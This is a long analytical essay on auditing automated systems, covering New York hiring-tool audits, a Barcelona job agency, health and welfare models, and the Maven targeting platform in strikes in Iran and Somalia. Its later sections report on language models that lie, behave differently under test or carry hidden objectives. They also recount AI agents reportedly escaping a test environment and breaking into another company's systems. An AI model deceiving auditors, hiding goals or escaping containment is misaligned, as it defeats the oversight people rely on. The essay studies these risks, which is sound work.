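Employers have even more freedom, because they decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit.

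For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to search employers' websites in autumn 2023 as if looking for a job. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 95% of employers without a confirmed audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided that theirs weren't covered, and some may have sent notices by email. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The title refers to this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

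The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. A lawyer might well advise against publishing, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a bad ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

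In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024. Their results were less favorable, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

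Many of these audits could not have shown how the tool treats an employer's own applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use invented data when real data are scarce. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the result had nothing to do with the tool.

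Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors left those people out of the ratios. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and doesn't know the sex of another 20 applicants, the published ratio is 0.90. If all 20 were women and the employer rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the audits that disclosed enough detail and calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that such an extreme pattern is unlikely, and when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked these details for most applicants.

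The city did little to catch any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest account, though its publisher, DCI, is a consultancy that carries out the bias audits the law requires. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline. Most never reached the department responsible, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had also checked 32 companies with published audits and found hardly any violations. The Comptroller found 17 potential ones, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data.

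The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations, including closer review of the audits, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. This is a serious gap because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them unless the employer tells them.

### An employment agency examined from end to end

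New York's law covers the tool, but a job seeker's chances also depend on the people who use it. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer sends in a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms and filters. TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns matching profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist from them. The employer then interviews people and decides whom to hire. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy over the five years to September 2022.

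Overall, the agency seemed to treat men and women alike. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The impact ratio is about 0.93, which would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. Shortlisting rates for men and women were less equal within different kinds of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
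|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for better-paid and full-time jobs. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average. The gap appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors, so women applying to lower-paid industries cannot alone explain it. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women.

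The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An auditor who tested only how the platform treated the candidates in the dataset would not have noticed the omission.

The evidence doesn't quite support Galdón-Clavell's description of the contrast as one between auditing a model and auditing a whole process, because nobody tested the model. TalentClue's owner disclosed neither the platform's matching method nor any bias tests, so the "model-only" result compares everyone who registered with everyone who was hired. The study does show that an equal average can hide large differences between kinds of job. An auditor who looked only at the platform could have found some of those differences by sorting its results by salary.

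The study also can't show who or what caused the gaps. The records don't include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% don't give their sex. Analysts were able to filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. That missing record may be the most useful finding for an auditor, since the agency could start keeping one immediately.

The result of an audit can also depend on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor could have passed a process in 2022 that she would have failed in 2017. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, but halving both rates would still have left a gap of more than three points. Something else had therefore changed, although no one had documented a deliberate correction.

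### What access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor who sees only the decisions in the Barcelona data can tell that women were less likely to be shortlisted for full-time jobs, but she can't tell whether the platform ranked them lower or the analysts passed over women it had ranked highly. With the platform's scores, she could compare each candidate's rank with the analyst's choice. To learn why the platform ranked women lower, if it did, she would need its code and the data used to build it. These might show, for example, that it marked people down for career breaks.

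Companies resist giving this much access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the auditor's size. Some auditors saw only the model's decision, while others also saw the score behind it or the calculations in the model's internal layers.

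Deeper access did little to improve estimates of bias. The artificial auditors had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger auditors, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them can measure it. A regulator who can't obtain a vendor's code could therefore still demand a large number of queries.

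Access mattered much more when the auditor had to check whether the answers were genuine. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries she made. Seeing the scores helped, and seeing the internal layers helped further. Audited companies and their systems may behave differently under test than in ordinary use, so an auditor who sees only decisions has to trust that she is examining the real system.

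Access to the internal layers of language models also helped the artificial auditors detect the models' lies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer. But even with full access and the most data, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the models told kinds of lies that the auditors hadn't trained on. Passing such a test would therefore certify only that a model didn't tell the kinds of lies its auditor had trained on.

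Goyal and colleagues didn't test how access to code or training data affects an audit, but they mention an earlier experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a language model. A team with access to the model's internal parameters and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. One experiment is weak evidence, but the Lavender case also suggests that such access matters. A list of the people Lavender marked would not have revealed the mislabelled civil defence workers in its training data.

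An auditor also needs time and the freedom to choose her questions. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Investigators under these limits could answer all seven questions correctly and still miss the most important question because it wasn't on the list.

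### Audit duties in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and will require its providers to manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after selling it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed in May moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell. The Act lets these providers assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. Galdón-Clavell also points out that the provider must monitor the system, but the organisation using the software holds much of the data on whom it shortlists and rejects.

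The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. From December 2027, a company that sells in Europe a new program for ranking job applicants will have to show that it has managed the risk of discrimination, but the Act won't require this of a company that sells an army a program for ranking targets, however similar the software. The main remaining check on targeting software is the weapons reviews described earlier.

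Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required organisations that use high-risk systems to assess them for discrimination every year. Like the European rules for hiring software, it didn't require an independent auditor. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June.

### What narrow audits have found

Defenders of audit duties can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a narrow audit is better than none. Without Local Law 144, the public would probably not have seen the low ratios in more than half of New York's audits. The law may also affect what employers do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. It may have stopped because the tools were biased, or only because an audit was too much trouble.

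Audits with little funding have also found serious faults. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. Much of their evidence comes from audits by Eticas, which also examined Barcelona Activa, so they are partly judging their own work. One of those audits examined a Latin American government's system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children and predict which were at risk. The auditors found that in practice it detected poverty, and that it often scored children unlike any in its training data.

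Outsiders in Argentina found problems in automated systems with less cooperation. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires showed that the training data for a system that predicted teenage pregnancy were contaminated, using only the system's published method. In another case, a court ordered experts to examine the capital's facial recognition system, which the authorities could legally use only to search for listed fugitives. The experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

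These successes also depended on what happened after the audit. The Argentine court could act on what its experts found. The government with the child-welfare system received its report in March 2020 and never released it, so families could not use the findings to challenge a score.

Defenders also point out that legislators and standards bodies can fix many of the faults described above. A revised DNA standard could require each laboratory to state, before testing, which samples it intends to analyse and the highest error rate it will accept, and to list, after testing, the samples it will refuse. New York could keep every audit in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, and require auditors to calculate ratios at the score an employer uses.

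It is less certain that anyone will make these changes, because the organisations under audit often help to write the rules. Industry lobbying, for example, influenced which hiring tools New York's law covers. Laboratories naturally prefer requirements they already meet, so Jin and colleagues want defence lawyers, among others, to help write forensic standards.

A narrow audit does harm when people mistake it for a broad one. A judge who hears that a laboratory complied with the standard may ask fewer questions about the software than if no standard existed. None of these studies measured how often that happens, so they don't show whether weak audits do more harm than good. But regulators could reduce the risk with little effort by requiring auditors to list what they did not test. In Maryland, that list would have included whether the laboratory's own analysts could correctly estimate the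 number of people in a mixed sample, and a defence lawyer could have read that line to the jury.

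## Harms that appear only after a system is in use

An auditor who lists what she didn't test can include only what she thought of. Some harms may come to light only when a system is making real decisions and somebody counts the results. If so, advance review can never be enough, however good its standard. Defenders of advance review can reply that most of these harms had a cause someone could have seen in the design, and that waiting for outcomes means letting people get hurt first. Auditors also can't learn from outcomes that nobody records. Hospitals keep detailed records of their patients, but armies publish very little about the people their strikes kill.

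### A health model that predicted cost

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use software to choose who gets this extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used model that gave each patient at a large teaching hospital a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

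The developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and had not included race among the inputs. Cost was a convenient label because sick people need more care and every treatment produces a bill.

Unlike most auditors, the researchers had a measure of illness separate from the score. They used the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to count each person's active chronic conditions, then compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

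The model predicted cost accurately, since care for Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it. An auditor who compared the model's predictions with actual costs would have passed it.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

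The fix was to change the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions. They also contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined cost with health cut this excess by 84%.

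A reader of the design documents could have seen that the model predicted cost and objected that cost is not the same as need. But she couldn't have known how large the gap was, and a hospital could have dismissed her objection as speculation. The records made it possible to measure the gap. The hospital could have done this with old records before it used a single score, so the harm did not have to happen first.

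The comparison relied on the hospital's recorded diagnoses, which miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor. If these unrecorded illnesses were more common among Black patients, the true gap was wider than the one the researchers found. The researchers would have found no gap if the hospital had kept only billing records.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam's experience is better evidence for live testing, because the city had looked for bias in advance and thought it had removed it. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look for error or fraud. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and the number of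 addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people could read.

In early tests the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others, and the gap almost disappeared. It then tried the model on real applications in 2023.

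In the pilot, bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch citizens more often than other people, and women more often than men. It also flagged more applicants than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who deserved investigation. The city stopped the project in November 2023 because it had achieved neither of its aims, fewer needless investigations and equal treatment.

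Reweighting balances a model on the cases used to test it. Later applicants may differ from the people officials investigated in earlier years, and then the balance no longer holds. An inspector could have read every line of Smart Check's code without finding the new bias, because the bias depended on who applied. The pilot was short, though, so each group contained few wrongly flagged people. The size of the reversed gap is therefore uncertain, and another three months might have produced a different result.

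One objection to Smart Check did not depend on the pilot's results. The city had consulted its Participation Council, whose members include benefit recipients and their advocates, and they opposed the project from the start. Their main complaint was that software of this kind treats people who ask for help as suspects, and equal error rates would not have resolved it. The pilot could show that Smart Check failed by the city's criteria, but people had been able to dispute those criteria while the model was still being planned.

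### Harm too rare for a test to find

Amsterdam's problem showed up quickly because wrongful flags were common. A rarer harm can get through a careful test unseen, and the arithmetic is simple. If a system goes wrong in a share r of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose testers run 300 trials and see no wrongful results. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. Even after this clean test, a force that used the system to strike 1,000 targets a day might strike up to ten of them wrongfully.

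Ten a day is an upper limit. The true figure may be zero, and the 300 trials are consistent with either. The limit after n trials without an error is roughly 3 / n, so it takes 3,000 error-free trials to lower the limit to one wrongful target a day, and 30,000 to lower it to one every ten days. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one target in 50 is a former military building that civilians now occupy, and the system wrongly approves half of these, for an overall error rate of 1%. Three hundred trials chosen at random would include about six such buildings, and there is a 5% chance that the system would get them all right. If a tester who suspected the problem picked ten converted buildings instead, that chance would fall to less than one in a thousand. But if she drew her trials from sites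 that analysts had checked the month before, no number of trials would reveal the fault.

Ten well-chosen tests can be better at finding a danger than 300 random ones, if someone has already thought of that danger. In live use, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day soon has far more cases than any test programme, including some that involve dangers nobody imagined. But it learns from them only if it finds out whom it hit.

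### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Public evidence establishes that the building was a school and looked like one. It stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's satellite analysis, cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), found that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and play markings beside a football pitch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

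The missiles also appear to have gone where they were aimed. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission ruled out an errant missile and spillover from an attack on the base, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its findings. If the mission is right about the aim, a pre-use review of the missile could not have prevented the attack, because the weapon worked.

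Counts of the dead differ, and there is no final one.

| Source of the count | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of the dead |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Livingstone gives the March figures, and Gulf News gives the state media's. The counts by the prosecutor and the independent investigators come from a newsletter, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The later counts are close to each other, so 168 is probably too high.

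How the school came to be on a target list is much less certain. The Pentagon has been investigating since March but has not published its report. In October, officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who told reporters they could not share everything.

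According to these officials, American intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier and never corrected the entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but wrote the note in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late.

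The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If that is right, they dated from about 2019, after the wall and playground had appeared, and their age would not explain the mistake. Someone could have looked at them and seen a school, so either nobody looked closely or the label "military" shaped what people saw.

The officials also blamed the pace. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Much of that work now took minutes in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for planners and commanders and by then included a language model.

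In remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to about two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his product, and his figures leave out later checks by lawyers and commanders. Even so, a planner with two and a half minutes per target has little time to consider whether a naval base has become a school.

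Maven's role in the error is disputed. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing published shows that Maven chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express, summarising the reporting, describes people at several stages who were highly confident in a wrong classification.

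Both accounts of Maven may be true. The software could have handled every record as its contract required while its users assumed that someone or something had checked the records. In that case, a code inspector would have found no fault, because the users were mistaken about what the program did. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. That suggests such a check was feasible before the strike, though not that it would have caught this case.

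The UN mission's account differs on one point, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly, which the mission called reckless and worse than negligence. A report about a commander and an outdated database entry could both have contributed, but they are different failures. A better database would have corrected the entry, but catching a false report about a person requires checking the site again.

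Some checks that might have helped no longer existed or went unused. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one. Officials said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, but they could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

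If the officials' account is accurate, an auditor could have found the problem at Minab before the strike. The database in effect applied a rule that a site stays military until somebody changes its entry. No one seems to have approved that rule for a day with 1,000 strikes, but asking how old each entry was would have revealed it. Rechecking the entries that had gone longest without a real check would have been quicker than random checks and more likely to find the school. If ten of 1,000 entries were wrong, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

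The outcomes showed that this particular weakness kills people. The Government Accountability Office had already reported long-standing deficiencies in the targeting database in 2020, and they were still there six years later.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

An analyst has to compare many strikes to tell whether software such as Maven makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars published on 18 November, attempts this for Somalia, where the United States has attacked the armed group al-Shabaab for well over a decade. Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and its models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The study reports that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced,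 and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

People who sell or defend military AI often say that it makes strikes more precise. If harm did not fall when Maven was introduced, that is a fair reason to doubt the claim, at least for the early version of Maven. It is much harder to show that Maven caused an increase in harm, because so much else changed at about the same time.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This relaxed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, so commanders could accept more risk with or without new software. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 air operations in four countries and linked the civilian toll to rules like these.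 The investigation also found that night attacks caused the largest share of casualties, so moving more strikes to night could raise the toll too.

The number of strikes rose as well. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 in Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four, an increase from six a year to about 55. If each strike were as dangerous as before, yearly civilian casualties would still have risen about ninefold, so only a comparison of harm per strike could provide evidence about the software.

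The timing makes it possible to partly separate the effects of the looser rules from those of Maven. From the end of March to December 2017 the looser rules applied without Maven, so an analyst could compare strikes in those months with strikes in 2018, when both were in place. But there were too few strikes for a firm answer. If the share that harmed civilians doubled from 10% to 20%, detecting the change reliably would take about 200 strikes in each period, by the formula used earlier for bias audits. There were barely more than 200 strikes in all of Trump's first term.

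It would help to compare Somalia with a country where the United States loosened its rules at the same time but did not introduce Maven. The United States loosened its rules for parts of Yemen in early 2017. But the Pentagon still hasn't declassified which strikes Maven assisted, even in Iraq and Syria, where the software arrived in the same month as in Somalia. An analyst who can't tell which strikes used it has to treat every strike after December 2017 as if it did. If Maven assisted only a few of them, a large effect on those few, good or bad, might not show up in the average.

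### Uncounted deaths

The comparison also depends on knowing how many civilians each strike harmed, and in Somalia the two main sources differ widely. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the strikes, has acknowledged six civilian deaths. Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي* summarises a Guardian investigation that gives both figures.

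On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven reached Somalia, AFRICOM struck a vehicle near El Buur and announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). A Pentagon inquiry found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). An auditor who checked only for compliance with those procedures would therefore have passed the strike. Whether Maven played any part in it is not public.

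Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that AFRICOM tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. It acknowledged none for the year. Some of the reports may have been false, since al-Shabaab has an interest in exaggerating. But Airwars' count, which relies heavily on public reports, can miss deaths in places that journalists can't reach.

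In 2025 AFRICOM stopped including casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in its strike announcements, according to From the Trenches World Report's *US Launches Airstrike in Somalia During Helicopter Raid Against al-Shabaab* (2026). The public lost its most direct official source on casualties in a year with at least 128 strikes, about twice the previous record, according to a count by the website Antiwar.com that the article cites. The Pentagon still publishes a yearly total of civilians killed, which was 153 for 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That total excludes the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and a total can't show what software did.

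AFRICOM still assesses some allegations. It confirmed that it carried out strikes near the town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but said the evidence did not show that they had more likely than not killed the 10 to 12 civilians reported dead. It did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. The Guardian spoke to witnesses and reported that 12 civilians had died, eight of them children. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 civilian deaths, but its figures cover 16 to 18 November and include deaths from ground fighting as well as air strikes. The two totals may therefore count different people.

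AFRICOM's standard of proof is reasonable for deciding whether the command is responsible for a particular death, but it is a bad way to estimate how many people a campaign kills, because every case with too little evidence counts as zero. Where investigators don't visit the site, most cases will have too little evidence. An analyst who used only confirmed deaths might conclude that a new system was safe when the military had just stopped investigating.

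### Records that would allow attribution

In February 2024, after air strikes in Iraq, an official at Central Command said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. It was the first such statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Outsiders can therefore connect the software to the strikes and to a named victim, but they still can't tell whether Maven found the target of the strike that killed him, or whether officers would have attacked it anyway.

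In 2019 American forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, Shabibi writes, drawing on Manson's book, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026.

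The software succeeded by the measure its engineers would normally use, because there was a vehicle where it detected one. If Barakat's account is true, the error came when someone mistook the vehicle for a threat. Maven's detection log would list a correct detection but not the two deaths, so a reviewer would also need a casualty list to see that better detection had put three farm workers in danger.

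To attribute harm to software, an investigator would need a record of each strike that includes

- which programs and versions detected, proposed or ranked the target;
- what data they used, and when a person last checked the data against the site itself;
- who reviewed the target, how long each review took, and what the reviewers changed;
- how much civilian harm the planners expected;
- what investigators found afterwards, including whether they visited the site or interviewed witnesses.

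She would also need records of the targets that people rejected. If officers turned down half of Maven's proposals and a tenth of those made by analysts, the strikes that went ahead could look equally accurate even though the software was much worse. She could not see this difference, or the danger of cutting the number of reviewers, from strike records alone.

The logs required by the draft Senate bill described earlier would cover the first two items. The logs alone would not provide a count of the dead, and armies often can't visit the places they bomb. Satellite images, hospital records and phone interviews can fill some of the gap. Investigators should also apply the same effort to strikes made with and without the software, or a difference in how hard they looked will look like a difference in harm.

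An army could collect some of this evidence without killing anyone. It could run the software alongside its existing staff without acting on the results, have a separate team check every target that either proposed, and compare the errors. A trial on a few thousand sites would include some that had changed hands since their last entry. But the army would have to arrange the trial before a war and keep paying for it afterwards, and GAO's survey suggests that even routine monitoring isn't assured at the Pentagon.

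## Systems whose values were learned and not written

If an investigator obtained complete records of a strike and learned that a language model had ranked the target, she would find no written rule explaining why the model put that building above the others. Developers make a language model by training software to predict text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the training adjusts. Sceptics conclude that nobody can audit the values of such a system, but others think auditors can find them by questioning the model and examining its internal workings.

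### A language model in Maven

Air Force Times reported during the Iran war that Maven used Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also describes commanders using the combined system to list and rank targets, such as radar stations or senior officers.

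Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on that helps people operate Maven's other components and does not directly recommend targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sits "on top" of existing software and can't launch a weapon. The Decoder, summarising the Guardian, attributes the legal evaluation to Palantir's system without naming Claude. An auditor would first need to establish whether the legal evaluation follows written rules or is drafted by a language model, because she can read the rules only in the first case.

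Embedded values can matter even in the smaller role. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that language models can look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A one-page brief can include only some of the evidence, so a model that tended to leave out doubts about who was in a building could influence a commander without recommending anything.

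In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That settles who is responsible for a strike, but it doesn't show an auditor whether the target list in front of the commander was fair. Lyngaas also notes that the law sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process armed forces may use AI.

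The model inside Maven has also changed. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a senior official who said in September that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. MyJoyOnline cites people who said Claude was still in use, including through Maven, until about the end of September. On either account, an audit of Claude would reveal little about its replacements, even if every other part of Maven stayed the same.

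### How training produces a preference

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its own answers. Each round adjusts the model's numbers to make it more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well.

Suppose officers rate a model's draft briefs and tend to prefer short, confident ones. A brief that mentions that a school may have moved into the building is longer and less confident, so it gets slightly lower marks. After thousands of ratings, the model learns to leave such doubts out. Nobody asked it to do this, and the officers might be appalled to find out. The ratings stood in for the quality of a brief, as cost stood in for illness in the hospital software.

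A model can also pick up a behaviour from descriptions of it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) wrote 40,000 documents about invented tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 displayed some odd behaviour. They trained a real model on the documents and then told it that it was PRISM-4, and it behaved as described. Ordinary training text also contains many descriptions of how AI systems act, so a developer may teach a model behaviour from text that nobody on her staff has read.

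Auditors can look for a learned preference by systematically asking many versions of the same question, an extension of the paired tests described earlier. They can also search the training data for examples that reward the behaviour, which could reveal its cause. But they have to know roughly what to look for among millions of documents, and the developer has to give them access.

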